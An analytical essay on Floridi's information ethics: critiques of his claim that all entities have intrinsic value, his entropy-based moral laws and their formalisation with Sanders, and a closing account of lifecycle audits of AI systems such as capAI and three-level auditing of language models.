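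Brey's view can explain almost as easily why a corpse deserves respect, as long as someone remembers the dead person. But suppose Mary has no family, and nobody knows of her except a surgeon who wants her organs. Brey could say that her body still has symbolic value as a human body, so using it as a store of spare parts is an affront to humanity. This is plausible, but it implies that the surgeon wrongs the rest of us rather than Mary, and most people would not describe it that way.

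The word "potentially" makes Brey's proposal hard to apply to the database. Two centuries of rainfall records qualify even if nobody has opened them for years, whereas random digits that no one will ever read do not, and few people would regret losing them. But almost anything might be useful to someone one day, and Brey suggests that perhaps everything has at least a little value of this kind. If so, he would respect as many things as Floridi does, though for different reasons. To keep the proposal narrower, he would have to say how likely a future use must be. This is awkward in practice but does not undermine the principle, since archivists with limited shelves already make such judgements.

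Floridi replied that Brey had reversed his argument, which was that things deserve respect because they have intrinsic value, not that everything deserving respect must have it. Similarly, he said, a driver who blames a flat battery when a car will not start does not imply that every car that fails to start has a flat battery, since some have run out of petrol. The comparison helps Brey more than Floridi. If several faults can stop a car, the driver has to test the battery before blaming it. If several kinds of value can make a rock worthy of respect, somebody has to show that intrinsic value is the kind that does so, and a code of conduct for geologists cannot show that.

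Floridi shifts the burden of proof. He asks whether anything in the universe is intrinsically worthless, finds no argument that anything is, and concludes that we should treat everything as valuable until "proven guilty". He writes that people need a reason to start hating something, but not to start loving it. Love needs no reason because nobody has to love anything in particular, but Floridi is proposing a duty, and people can reasonably ask for grounds before they accept a duty, even one that other duties often outweigh.

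Floridi later put the argument in logical form when he answered the philosopher Edward Howlett Spence, who had asked for independent reasons to accept the thesis. Floridi replied that his reasons counted against the thesis's denial, and that a claim is true if its denial is false. The logic is sound, but he has argued only that nobody has a good case for the denial, not that the denial is false. The lack of a good case for the denial doesn't make the thesis true, just as the lack of a good case that the number of stars is even doesn't make the number odd.

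Floridi also offers a positive foundation, which he calls the "ontic trust". In English law, a trustee manages assets that a donor has given for the benefit of others. Floridi imagines a similar pact that every agent joins simply by coming into existence:

- The assets are everything in the infosphere.
- The donors are all past and present generations of agents.
- The trustees are the individual agents of the present.
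- The beneficiaries are all present and future agents and receivers.

This is an attractive account of how people should look after a library or a valley. It does not show that anything can benefit a pebble, because listing the pebble among the beneficiaries already assumes that something can.

Brey also argues that information ethics cannot rank things. If everything has value simply as an informational entity, a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste, and whatever makes the human being worth more lies outside the theory. Floridi replies with a comparison from Descartes, that all physical things take up space but differ in size. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks things must share a property equally. But it leaves unclear what the degrees of value measure, and being an informational entity, unlike taking up space, does not seem to come in amounts.

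Floridi has since suggested ranking entities by how much they contribute to the welfare of the infosphere, with God at the top, if God exists, and a biological virus near the bottom. But valuing something for what it contributes treats it as a means, so this ranking does not measure intrinsic value, and it also seems to place Mary very low.

Brey asks why one account of intrinsic value has to fit everything, when organisms, rocks and works of art might matter for different reasons. Floridi replies that there is no single correct account and that several can support one another, "like stones in an arch". If so, Floridi has no reason to exclude Brey's account, and the case for adding his own depends on finding something that deserves respect and that no other account covers.

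### Whether a description can confer value

Capurro goes further than Brey and denies that value is a property of things. In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, he argues that value arises from how people live together and use things. Diamonds, for example, are worth nothing until people want them. Human beings are different because they do the valuing. He calls them "invaluable", meaning that they cannot be assigned a value as things can, and connects this with Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Capurro had applied a similar idea to data two years earlier, in *Towards an Ontological Foundation of Information Ethics* (2006). He argued that people should protect digital records because damage to them can ruin lives. The protection is for the sake of "the human dimensions they refer to", not because the data have any dignity.

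Floridi objected that this conflates economic and moral value, and that an evaluation may recognise a value instead of creating it. He asked whether a person whom nobody valued would have no value. Capurro replied, in a note added to the online version of his paper, that people are not things, and that it makes no sense to speak of a thing's value without someone to value it. This reply protects a child whom nobody cares about, but it does not clearly protect Mary, who has never valued anything and never will. Capurro's position therefore faces much the same difficulty that Floridi raised for Kant.

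After reading Floridi's reply, Capurro conceded that he had been wrong to think the infosphere was digital, but he still accused Floridi of Platonism. In 2006, Capurro had pointed out that Floridi's thesis restates the old metaphysical formula that being and goodness go together. Floridi does not deny that his view comes from this tradition. He told Brey that the real issue is whether Being and Goodness are two sides of one concept, as Plato, Augustine and Spinoza thought in their different ways. He admits that agreeing with them does not prove him right.

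His admission affects how much the method of abstraction can do for the theory. A description at a chosen level picks out features of a thing but does not add any. Floridi says that studying chemistry does not turn water into H2O, and he thinks that describing a tree as an informational entity likewise does not make it one. Brey doubts the parallel, because learning a tree's age from its rings requires the concepts of a tree, a ring and time, and a Martian might have none of them. If information depends on the reader in this way, it cannot give the tree a value that is independent of everyone.

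Floridi can answer the Martian example with a claim from his wider philosophy, that reality ultimately consists of differences that exist whether or not anyone notices them. But he also holds that nobody can know these differences as they are in themselves, and Brey asks why we should believe that something unknowable gives objects their value.

Even if Floridi's informational description fits everything, someone could accept it and still ask why the thing described matters. Floridi recognizes this difficulty. He agrees with the philosopher David Hume that nobody can derive a value from facts that contain none, and he writes that "a drained and dry container cannot fill itself". His solution is that reality has always contained value. He concedes that a materialist will struggle to believe this, and that it may take "a spiritualistic form of naturalism" to find the approach attractive.

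The usefulness of the informational level does not establish the missing value either. Replying to another critic, Bernd Carsten Stahl, Floridi argued that this level works well for discussing ethics inclusively, without putting human beings at the centre. Someone who doubts that ethics should include everything does not share that aim, so the level's usefulness gives them no reason to change their mind.

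### Sentience and relationship

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer draws the boundary much earlier, at sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy things. Himma quotes his comparison of a stone with a mouse. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it cannot suffer and therefore has no interests. A mouse would suffer, so it has an interest in not being kicked. Singer concludes that sentience is the only defensible limit of concern for others. He thinks a boundary at intelligence or reason would be arbitrary, and Floridi says the same about a boundary at sentience.

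Singer thus identifies a relevant difference of the kind that Floridi's argument rules out. Floridi can repeat that an explosion damages even a statue, but Singer could agree and still ask for whom the world is now worse. It is worse for anyone who misses the statue. But if nobody does, Floridi has to say that the world can be worse without being worse for anyone, and Singer's view gives us no reason to believe that.

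The sentience view has its own difficulties. It implies that Mary has no claim for her own sake and that Floridi's cloned cows are not wronged. Taylor would add that it ignores what a drought does to an oak. A defender can accept these results and explain our discomfort by the effects on creatures that do feel. Some readers will find these results unacceptable, but Floridi's main charge against the view, that its boundary is arbitrary, is mistaken.

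For Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, philosophers known for their work on the moral standing of robots, standing depends on how people encounter something and live with it, rather than on a qualifying property. On this relational view, we do not normally examine a creature's properties before deciding whether it can make demands on us. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when we meet another person face to face. Capurro also appeals to Levinas, though he ties moral dignity to the bodily life that human beings share. From a relational standpoint, Floridi widens the range of things that qualify as far as possible, but he still starts by deciding what qualifies.

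This approach explains some cases well, such as Hector's body. It also explains why parents who have held and named a stillborn child may want a funeral whatever anyone tells them about its nervous system. It works less well when the relationships themselves are bad. A slave-owning household had a settled way of living with the people it enslaved. To condemn that way of life, we have to point to something about those people that the household ignored, such as their suffering or their wish to be free, and then we are relying on properties again. Floridi's question about the person whom nobody values is also hard for anyone who makes moral standing depend on relationships.

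### What would change their minds

In ordinary cases, all these views can condemn the destruction of the Buddhas or the careless deletion of medical records, though they disagree about who is wronged. When the thing destroyed will never matter to anyone, like the database of random digits or the windscreens that a hailstorm breaks, Floridi thinks the world loses a little value, while most of his critics think it loses none.

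Brey would have to reconsider if someone described a thing that plainly deserves respect regardless of its uses, its meaning and people's feelings about it. Floridi's examples are meant to do this, but it is hard to be sure that none of these factors affects our judgment. Himma asks instead for an argument that starts from a common moral belief and leads to the conclusion that mere existence has value, as directly as the belief that cruelty is wrong leads to the conclusion that animals' interests matter.

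Floridi has said that he would stop respecting a thing for its own sake if someone proved it intrinsically worthless. Singer's argument looks like such a proof, at least for stones, since nothing can be better or worse for them. Floridi does not accept it because he starts from the intuition that a universe with nobody to judge its value would still be morally valuable, and that it would be better if it contained more.

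That universe will not persuade Capurro, because whoever imagines it and finds it good is doing the valuing. Floridi can reply that a judgement made now may be about a place where nobody makes judgements, just as a geologist can say how hot the Earth was before there was life on it. This reply works if value, like temperature, was there before anyone measured it, but Capurro thinks value depends on someone doing the valuing.

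## How an action is judged by its effect on the infosphere

Floridi thinks everything has a little value, but this alone doesn't settle which actions wrong a thing, or how badly. He holds that an action is bad if it increases entropy in the infosphere, and good if it prevents or removes entropy or makes the infosphere richer. He set this out as four moral laws in 1999, and in the same year he and Sanders tried to express part of it in mathematics.

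### What counts as entropy

Entropy, as Floridi uses the term, depends on meaning and content. It rises as things wear out or lose their form, and falls as the infosphere becomes richer. In a footnote, he distinguishes this sense from two others. In physics, entropy measures disorder and rises, for example, when ice melts in a drink. In communication theory, it is a statistical property of messages regardless of what they mean, so a string of nonsense may have the same entropy as a sensible sentence.

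In his paper on intrinsic value, Floridi defines entropy as the "destruction, pollution and depletion" of information objects, where depletion means a marked loss of quantity, content, quality or value. He adds corruption and "any form of impoverishment of being" in the 2006 overview, and uses the term "metaphysical entropy" in the 2013 book. A drawback of including loss of value in the definition is that we have to know what is valuable before we can recognise entropy.

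The 1999 paper gives the most specific account, a tentative table of 27 properties that help the infosphere to exist or flourish. Beside most of them, Floridi names the opposing form of entropy. Here are some of the entries:

| Group | Properties | Opposing forms of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | consistency, actual existence | inconsistency, absence |
| Humanistic | safety, confidentiality, accuracy | loss or destruction, disclosure, inaccuracy |
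| Illuministic | dissemination, accessibility, order | secrecy, inaccessibility, disorder |
| Constructionist | absence of useless redundancy | redundancy |

Disorder is only one of many entries in the table, so Floridi's entropy is much broader than untidiness. The entries can also conflict. A hospital that emails a patient's file to every employee replaces secrecy with dissemination, which is listed as a gain, and confidentiality with disclosure, which is listed as a loss.

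Some wrongs seem to involve no entropy. Floridi imagines a husband who reads his wife's diary without permission and finds only memories of their love. The diary is undamaged, but Floridi still thinks the husband acted wrongly. He holds that a person's private information is part of her, so the husband damages his wife by creating a copy of a piece of her that she no longer controls. This explanation requires us to take literally Floridi's claim that "we are our information". We can condemn the husband for betraying his wife's trust without accepting that claim.

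### The four laws

Floridi words the laws in terms of what ought to happen to the infosphere, but says that anyone can easily rewrite them as instructions to agents. In that form, the 1999 version runs:

0. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere (the "null law").
1. Prevent entropy.
2. Remove entropy.
3. Promote the welfare of information by increasing its quantity, quality and variety.

In the paper on intrinsic value, Floridi numbers the laws from 1 to 4 and drops the name "null law". In the 2006 overview, published in book form in 2008, he restores the name and again numbers the laws from zero. Readers therefore have to check which law "the first law" refers to. Even in 1999, Floridi once uses the phrase for the law he numbered zero.

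The first three laws hardly change between versions, but the last one does. As worded in 1999, it seems to imply that filling a disk with new files is a small good, because this adds to the quantity of information. The second version adds a duty to protect the infosphere. In the overview, Floridi asks agents to help entities and the whole infosphere flourish by "preserving, cultivating and enriching their properties". This is an improvement, because what helps a thing flourish depends on what kind of thing it is, and adding information does not always help.

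Floridi ranks wrongs by the number of the law they break, and an agent deserves more blame for breaking a lower-numbered law. For example, one librarian pours coffee over a manuscript (breaking law 0), another ignores a leaking roof (law 1), a third leaves wet books to rot (law 2), and a fourth never adds to the collection (law 3). If the stakes are similar, it is plausible to blame the first librarian most and the fourth least. But the ranking does not account for the amount of damage. Spilling coffee on one page breaks a lower-numbered law than leaving ten thousand books to rot, and few people would call it worse. The ranking is credible only if other things are equal, a condition that Floridi does not state.

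An action is commendable if it satisfies the null law and at least one of the three positive laws. Drying a wet book without damaging it, for example, qualifies. The best action satisfies all four laws. Floridi says he lists the laws in order of increasing moral value, but also that none of the three positive laws has a higher status than another. These statements are compatible only if the order matters for blame and not for praise.

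Few good actions meet even the lower standard for praise. Mending the library roof destroys some old slates, so it causes a little entropy. Floridi says that such actions have a "balanced" positive value, because the infosphere is better afterwards. He writes the condition as:

action information − action entropy > 0

Floridi strongly doubts that quantities can do more than illustrate moral reasoning, so he is not offering a formula for judging actions. An action that leaves the level of entropy unchanged is either morally insignificant or equally good and bad.

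Floridi sees it as an advantage of his theory that any improvement, however small, deserves praise. Under consequentialism, he thinks, only the best available action is good enough. He also refuses to rank good actions performed in different circumstances. He says that keeping one's dignity in a Nazi prison camp is no better or worse than giving a stranger a lift on a rainy day, because both people did their best to improve the infosphere. This reason is surprising in a theory that puts the receiver first, since how hard someone tried is a fact about the agent.

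### Wrongs that nothing later can redeem

Floridi describes evil as "monotonic", a term from logic for a conclusion that no further premise can overturn. His example is torturing an innocent child, which stays wrong whatever happens afterwards. A consequentialist has to allow, at least in theory, that enough later happiness could justify it. Goodness is not monotonic, because a well-meant action can turn out badly. But Floridi thinks goodness is resilient, because other people's patience, care and forgiveness make up for many mistakes. Someone who drives too fast through a city may hurt nobody because the pedestrians are careful, though the driver has no right to rely on their care.

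Monotonic evil is hard to reconcile with balanced goodness. Floridi wrote in 1999 that an increase in entropy may be inevitable but is "never morally justified". When a surgeon amputates a gangrenous leg to save a patient's life, the operation is good by the test of balance, but the surgeon has knowingly destroyed part of the patient's body. If no increase in entropy is ever justified, the amputation is unjustified, which is hard to believe.

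Floridi suggests a milder view in the paper on intrinsic value, where he says that a destructive process may still deserve respect for other, overriding reasons. On this reading, entropy always counts against an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. This gives the right answer about the surgeon, but it also allows a good enough result to outweigh any harm, which the example of the tortured child was meant to rule out. To keep both answers, Floridi would have to distinguish wrongs that nothing can outweigh from ordinary damage, and the four laws do not do this.

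### Why a thing cannot be evil

Strictly speaking, Floridi calls only actions evil, not things, because he holds that everything has at least a minimal value. A logical contradiction ranks lowest on his scale and has no value because it cannot exist. A thing that was evil in itself would have to rank even lower, so it could not exist either.

An action can have negative moral value because it affects other things. An action that damages its receiver is "unworthy". Agents should treat it with what Floridi calls disrespect, which means not causing it, or preventing, removing or changing it. Whoever performs such an action deserves disrespect only as its source. Nobody has to intend the damage, so a natural process can be unworthy too.

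Actions are also informational entities, so they ought to have minimal value like everything else. Floridi's solution is that a process deserves no respect "insofar as it denies existence", which leaves room for respect in so far as it exists. The same distinction would let us say that a landmine has value in so far as it exists, and none in so far as its makers designed it to destroy. Floridi has to say instead that only the explosion is evil. In practice this makes little difference, because he can still recommend destroying the mine to prevent the explosion.

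Floridi and Sanders consider the objection that this view does not do justice to the reality of pain. They compare it to complaining that quantum physics does not do justice to tables and chairs. The comparison is fair if the question is whether pain is real, since a table is no less real for consisting of particles. But people who raise the objection usually want to know why pain matters so much more than a scratch on a rock, which the comparison doesn't explain.

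Floridi concludes that an infosphere where nothing changed would contain no evil. It could still be worse than another infosphere, for instance if it lacked a library that the other had. States of the infosphere can therefore be better or worse, but only a change from one state to another can be evil. The mathematical version of the theory starts from this distinction.

### Putting states in order

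Floridi and Sanders (1999) developed that version in *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*. They confined it to cyberspace because a computer system has precisely defined states.

In the section *Entropy structures*, they start with a set *X* that contains every state the system can be in. The system may be a single text editor or the whole of cyberspace. They then order the states, where *x* ≤ *x′* means that state *x′* has at least as much entropy as *x*. The ordering must have two properties:

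- It is reflexive: *x* ≤ *x* for every state.
- It is transitive: if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z*.

Two states are equivalent, written *x* ~ *x′*, if each is ≤ the other. The set, the ordering and the equivalence relation together form an entropy structure.

The easiest way to order the states is to choose a level function λ, which assigns a number to each. Then *x* ≤ *x′* whenever λ(*x*) ≤ λ(*x′*). A level function ranks every pair of states, because any two numbers can be compared. Other orderings may leave some pairs unranked.

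An action *A* takes the system from a state before to a state after. It may have several possible results from the same starting point, and *x A x′* means that *A* can lead from *x* to *x′*. Floridi and Sanders, in *Entropy-changing actions*, give four definitions:

| Term | Printed definition |
|---|---|
| *A* is good | Whenever *x A x′*, *x′* ≤ *x* |
| *A* is evil | For some *x* and *x′*, *x A x′* and *x* ≤ *x′* |
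| *A* is benign | Whenever *x A x′*, *x* ~ *x′* |
| *A*₁ is more evil than *A*₀ | Whenever *x A*₀ *x′* and *x A*₁ *x″*, *x′* ≤ *x″* |

Floridi and Sanders count an action as good only if its effects are good in every possible run, but bad effects in a single run make it evil. They chose this deliberately, because they think one bad instance is enough to condemn an action.

These definitions omit part of the later informal account, in which an evil action damages its receiver "severely and unnecessarily". Here any increase in entropy makes an action evil, however small or unavoidable the increase is.

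### A noisy channel and a virus

Floridi and Sanders work through five examples: a communications medium, a virus, a program that roams the web, an editor and a case outside cyberspace. In the first, one computer sends data to another through an imperfect medium. The state consists of two lists of equal length. One list holds the items sent so far, and the other holds the items received. The level function λ counts the places where the lists differ.

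Suppose the first computer has sent four numbers and the third arrived wrong, so λ = 1. The computer now sends a fifth number, 7.

| | Sent | Received | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 8, 5, 2 | 3, 8, 6, 2 | 1 |
| The fifth item arrives intact | 3, 8, 5, 2, 7 | 3, 8, 6, 2, 7 | 1 |
| The fifth item arrives corrupted | 3, 8, 5, 2, 7 | 3, 8, 6, 2, 9 | 2 |

Sending data through a medium that can corrupt an item is evil because it can raise λ. If the medium never corrupts anything, λ stays the same and sending is benign.

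For the virus, a state again has two parts, the computer's actual program state and the state its specification requires. In *Virus*, Floridi and Sanders define λ as the number of bits that differ between the two. A virus raises λ as soon as it installs itself, even if it then does nothing for months, because its code is not supposed to be there.

They admit that the exact number of changed bits means little, since one wrong bit in the wrong place can have unpredictable consequences. A dormant virus that changed 2,000 bits without doing harm would have a higher λ than one that stopped a hospital pump by flipping a single bit, even though the second is worse.

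### Testing the definitions

As printed, the definition of evil contains a mistake. It condemns an action that does nothing:

1. Let *A* leave every state as it is, so that *x A x*.
2. Since ≤ is reflexive, *x* ≤ *x*, so *A* meets the definition of evil with *x′* = *x*.

The same action also meets the definitions of good and benign. In the communication example, even a perfect medium counts as evil, because λ = 1 before and after the fifth item arrives, and 1 ≤ 1.

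The repair is to use a strict ordering. Let *x* < *x′* mean that *x* ≤ *x′* but not *x′* ≤ *x*. An action is then evil if, for some *x* and *x′*, *x A x′* and *x* < *x′*. Floridi and Sanders almost certainly meant this. Their abstract describes evil actions as those that "increase the entropy ordering", and their 2001 paper asks whether the state after the action is "greater". With the repair, and an ordering that ranks every pair of states, every action is either good or evil and never both. The benign actions are then a subset of the good ones. (In the 2001 paper, confusingly, a benign action is one that lowers entropy.)

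The repair keeps the rule that one bad run makes the whole action evil. That rule suits the brakes of a train, where a single failure may kill people. It is less useful for ordinary communication, because every real medium corrupts something sooner or later. Under this rule, a channel that corrupts one item in a million and a channel that corrupts every second item are both evil.

The definition of "more evil" does not distinguish between these two channels. Starting from λ = 1, each channel can produce either 1 or 2. The bad channel is more evil only if every result of the good one is no worse than every result of the bad one, and this fails when the good channel produces 2 and the bad one produces 1. The definition depends on which results are possible, not on how often they occur. One solution is to compare the average increase in λ per item, which is 0.000001 for the good channel and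 0.5 for the bad one.

The communication example also cannot represent a repair. Each transmission adds one item to each list and leaves the earlier items alone, so λ either stays the same or rises by 1. Suppose the first computer resends the spoiled third item and the 5 now arrives safely. The other computer has the right number, but the old mismatch is still in the lists and λ is still 1. Law 2, on removing entropy, therefore cannot be applied in this system. This is a fault of the example, not of the general definitions. If we add an action that overwrites the wrong 6 with a 5, λ falls from 1 to 0 and the action is good.

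Prevention is harder to represent because the definitions compare the state before an action with the state after it. An antivirus program that blocks a virus may leave the computer as it was, so the action is merely benign, although law 1 makes it commendable. The definition of "more evil" helps because it compares two actions from the same starting point, and letting the virus in is more evil than blocking it.

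The verdict can also depend on where an action ends. If a program corrupts a file and then restores it, the first step is evil, but the two steps taken as a single action are benign because they leave the file unchanged. This conflicts with Floridi's claim that nothing later can redeem an evil action, unless the state includes a record of the damage.

### Who chooses the ordering?

All these verdicts depend on an ordering that somebody has to supply, as Floridi and Sanders acknowledge in *Entropy-based Information Ethics*. They write that the contents of cyberspace are objective but our evaluation of them is "naturally subjective". The same person may be a proper recipient of an email in one situation and an eavesdropper in another. They warn that the notion of entropy risks becoming circular unless people already have a view of what is good and bad structure. In the *Introduction*, they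 add that "ordinary judgement underlies the choice of ordering".

An action is evil because it increases entropy, and it increases entropy because it leads to a worse state. This explanation would be circular if we then said that the state is worse because evil actions lead to it. Floridi and Sanders avoid the circularity by having people judge the states first. But the mathematics then works with any judgement. If we replace λ with −λ in the communication example, corrupting data becomes good, and every definition still works as well as before.

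Whether an action counts as evil can depend on the choice of specification. In *Information Ethics is a non-standard Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders mention a virus that turns out to repair the millennium bug, the fault that made some programs misread the year 2000. If the specification describes the program as its makers wrote it, with two-digit years, the repair raises λ and is evil. If it describes what the program should do, the repair lowers λ. Spyware that works exactly as its maker specified has a λ of 0 by the maker's standard, regardless of its effect on the people it monitors.

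The formalism separates two tasks. In the paper's *Conclusion*, Floridi and Sanders leave the choice of an ordering to common-sense values, and use rigorous reasoning to establish how an action changes a state's place in that ordering. This can make a disagreement clearer. If two people agree on which files a program deletes but disagree about whether those files are useful records or clutter, they know that studying the code further will not settle the matter.

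The division also saves work. If two components of a system each have 1,000 possible states, the pair may have a million, so tracing every consequence of an action soon becomes impractical. An ordering lets the analyst concentrate on one aspect. Even so, Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that no formula could answer every ethical question about cyberspace. Such questions can include whether a given program will ever stop running, which no general method can decide.

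Their account of the ordering is in tension with Floridi's own paper of the same year, where he says that the well-being of the infosphere gives an "objective" basis for judgements of right and wrong, which bind all agents everywhere. One way to reconcile the two is to take "subjective" to mean "dependent on the situation". A recipient differs from an eavesdropper largely in having permission to read the message, and the description of the state could include that permission. Including more facts of this kind would leave less to personal opinion, but someone would still have to decide that reading without permission is worse than reading with it, and the claim that every entity has some minimal value is too general to justify that judgement.

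### When entities conflict

Floridi's laws concern the whole infosphere, so he can allow the destruction of one thing for the sake of the rest. He warns against improving one region at the expense of the whole. He thinks entropy may increase when projects compete, even if everyone involved is trying to follow the laws. His general advice is to respect and look after all entities for their own sake, "if you can".

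This leaves open how to compare gains and losses of different kinds. Suppose three doctors at a hospital cannot open files they need, and nobody has read a file improperly. The hospital then opens its records to the whole ward. All three doctors get access, but two people read files they should not have seen. If each problem adds 1 to λ, then λ falls from 3 to 2, and the change is good. If each improper reading adds 2 instead, λ rises from 3 to 4, and the change is evil.

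The hospital could refuse to set such weights and call one state better than another only if it is no worse in either respect and better in at least one. The two states then cannot be ranked, so a change from one to the other is not good, evil or benign. That may be a more honest result, but it gives no guidance to whoever has to decide. Floridi's table of properties does not help either, since it lists both confidentiality and accessibility without weighting them.

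### Is order always good?

The philosopher Wu Kun (2017), in *Good*, thinks Floridi has chosen the wrong standard. Wu takes him to equate entropy with disorder and disorder with evil. Wu argues that if people excluded all entropy, nature would stop changing, thought would become rigid and society would end in a fascist dictatorship. He thinks goodness lies in a proper tension between order and disorder. He adds that the scientific concept of entropy concerns only the form of information, whereas ethics concerns its meaning and use.

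The last point does not apply to Floridi, who had said in 1999 that his concept was about meaning. The point about dictatorship is also weaker than it looks, because a government that censors newspapers increases secrecy and reduces the variety of information, which Floridi counts as entropy and a loss of welfare. But his table lists order and stability as good without limit, and too much of either can do harm. For instance, some pines release most of their seeds only after a fire, so preventing every fire would protect each tree but might still ruin the forest.

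Floridi's best reply is that he never asked people to leave things as they are. He compares the moral agent to a gardener, who changes the environment for the better and must know a lot to do so. A good gardener prunes, and a good forester sometimes lets a fire burn. He also dismisses the idea of a "ridiculous struggle against thermodynamics".

In *Infosphere to Ethosphere*, White agrees with Wu that order is not necessarily good in itself, and cites the Occupy Wall Street protesters, who disrupted an order they considered unjust. White also objects that Floridi cannot describe the whole world as information and still keep informational entropy separate from physical entropy. The second objection is not decisive, because one thing can have several measures. Burning a letter increases physical entropy whatever is written on it, but the moral loss depends on what the letter was.

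The protesters are a harder case. Floridi and Sanders can choose an ordering that ranks an unjust but peaceful city below a just and noisy one, and the protest may then reduce entropy. But if they can always adjust the ordering this way, no example could count against the theory, and the null law would mean only that we shouldn't make things worse. To say more than that, Floridi has to commit to a particular ordering, and Wu and White can then ask whether it overvalues order.

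## How lifecycle audits of AI systems work

A lifecycle audit is a structured review of an AI system against stated norms at each stage from design to retirement. Floridi and Sanders could leave open which states of a system count as worse, but an audit requires someone to decide beforehand what the system ought to do and how much failure is acceptable. Floridi has worked on this practical problem since the early 2020s, often with Jakob Mökander, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford.

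### What an auditor does

In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues define auditing as gathering and evaluating evidence about what an entity does or is like, and reporting the result to the people concerned. They expect auditing to help for three reasons: regular and open procedures improve governance, early attention to design prevents some harm, and auditors judge more objectively if they work independently of the people under review.

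The auditor may come from a government body, an outside firm, an industry association or a separate department of the company that built the system. Auditors check the system against norms, which may be laws, technical standards or the company's announced values. Their evidence comes from documents, interviews, training data, test results and records of the system in operation. They may then list faults for the developers to correct, issue a certificate or advise against launch.

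A test of outputs covers much less than a lifecycle audit. Suppose a tester sends a bank's loan software 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the software refuses more of the women. The tester has found something important without knowing how the bank built the software, but can't tell from the result whether the fault lies in the training data, the goal the developers set or a recent update. A lifecycle audit can trace the cause if the developers kept records, but it can miss the fault altogether if the auditors only read those records and nobody runs the test.

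Many audits take their norms from five principles that Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues published in *An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2018), the report of a European forum called AI4People. The group compared 47 principles from six earlier documents, found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of them, and added a fifth, explicability.

- **Beneficence:** AI should promote the well-being of people and the planet.
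- **Non-maleficence:** it should not cause harm, for instance by invading privacy.
- **Autonomy:** people should keep the power to decide, including the power to choose which decisions they hand over.
- **Justice:** AI should spread its benefits fairly and not discriminate.
- **Explicability:** people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

An auditor can't check a system directly against a principle like justice, because its demands can conflict. For example, women are safer drivers on average, so an insurer that ignores sex overcharges them, while one that uses it to set prices discriminates against careful men. Someone has to settle such conflicts and turn the answer into a requirement the auditor can test.

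### Organisation, model and application

Large language models make it harder to decide what an auditor should examine, because one company may train a model that thousands of others build into their products. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues therefore propose audits at three levels. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures. A model audit tests the model before release, when nobody yet knows all its uses. An application audit tests a particular product that uses the model.

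Suppose a hospital uses such a product to summarise patients' notes. The governance auditor would check who at the developer has the authority to delay a release. The model auditor might measure how often the model invents facts, and the application auditor might measure how often the summaries leave out an allergy. None of these audits could replace the others, because a model that rarely invents facts may still omit allergies, and a well-run company can still release a poor model.

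Mökander and colleagues argue that the three audits provide effective assurance only if auditors coordinate them. For example, if the model auditor finds that the model handles drug names badly, the hospital's auditor needs to know. The levels also overlap in practice, since model auditors often have to review the training data and a company that builds applications may need its own governance audit. The scheme can be combined with a lifecycle procedure, because it divides the work by what the auditor examines and the procedure divides it by when the examination takes place.

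### capAI, from design to retirement

Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) published *capAI* for companies that expected to need it under the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. The draft required an assessment of high-risk systems but did not explain how to carry one out. *capAI* discloses that Floridi had belonged to the expert group whose ethics guidelines the draft built on.

The core of the procedure is an internal review protocol with 40 items. Each item lists a statement to confirm, the supporting information to attach and the person who must answer.

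| Stage | Items | What the organisation documents | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | Its values and who upholds them; the system's purpose, performance criteria and environmental impact | Top manager, project manager |
| Development | 11 | The data, the model, the risks of each, and performance in training | Project manager, data scientist |
| Evaluation | 11 | Performance on new data, patterns of failure, and the plan for deployment | Project manager, data scientist, product owner |
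| Operation | 7 | Plans for monitoring, updates, complaints and periodic ethical review | Product owner, top manager |
| Retirement | 2 | The risks of switching the system off, and a plan for them | Product owner, top manager |

During **design**, for example, a senior manager at the bank with the loan software writes down the bank's values and publishes them. The project manager then sets the performance criteria before anyone writes code, because teams under pressure are tempted to redefine success once they see the results.

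The choice of measure matters a great deal. If one applicant in 100 will fail to repay, software that approves everybody is right 99 per cent of the time and useless. Its accuracy is the share of all its predictions that are correct. Its recall is the share of actual defaulters that it catches:

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 0 ÷ (0 + 1) = 0

For rare events, *capAI* therefore recommends combining recall with precision, the share of the software's alarms that are correct. It also warns against predicting the wrong thing. Courts that want to know whether a defendant is dangerous should not use software that predicts arrests, since an arrest is not the same as a serious offence.

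In **development**, the project manager documents the data and checks whether they are accurate, complete and representative. The bank would find that its records show repayment only for people it lent to, so they contain no evidence about whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The data scientist records how the model performs in training and justifies its main settings.

**Evaluation** begins with data the model has not seen. The data scientist tests the model on extreme values and on legally protected attributes such as sex, and looks for patterns in its errors. For example, it might misjudge self-employed people, whose income varies from month to month. The product owner plans the launch, which might start with a small group of customers, and confirms that the model still meets the criteria in real use.

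In **operation**, the main danger is that the model gradually becomes less accurate. A model that learned from years of low interest rates may misjudge applicants when rates rise, even if its code hasn't changed. The product owner therefore has to describe how the bank will notice such changes and when it will act. The bank must also have a complaints process for "users of the AI system", but the user in a bank is the loan officer, so a refused applicant may not count as one despite having more reason to complain.

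**Retirement** has only two items, which cover the risks of switching the system off and the plan for handling them. The bank has to decide what to do with leftover data and who may still open the model. It also has to find any systems that depend on the model, such as a fraud program that reads the old credit scores.

Floridi and his co-authors put 31 of the 40 items before regular operation because early decisions largely determine how the system will perform. This is reasonable, but a completed protocol can't prove that the system was monitored, because the seven items on operation mostly require plans and schedules. A bank could complete all seven on launch day and never carry out the monitoring it described.

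The procedure produces three documents. The internal review protocol stays confidential, although the company may have to disclose it in a legal dispute. A summary datasheet goes into a public EU database and lists the system's purpose, status and provider. An optional external scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and others.

An outsider may learn little from such a scorecard, as the specimen shows. In the specimen, an imaginary retailer lists fairness, transparency and inclusion as its values and states that its recommendation system uses customers' gender and age. The four panels include no error rates and no comparison of how men and women fare. The full procedure also calls for an overall risk score, but a score summarises such results without letting anyone check them.

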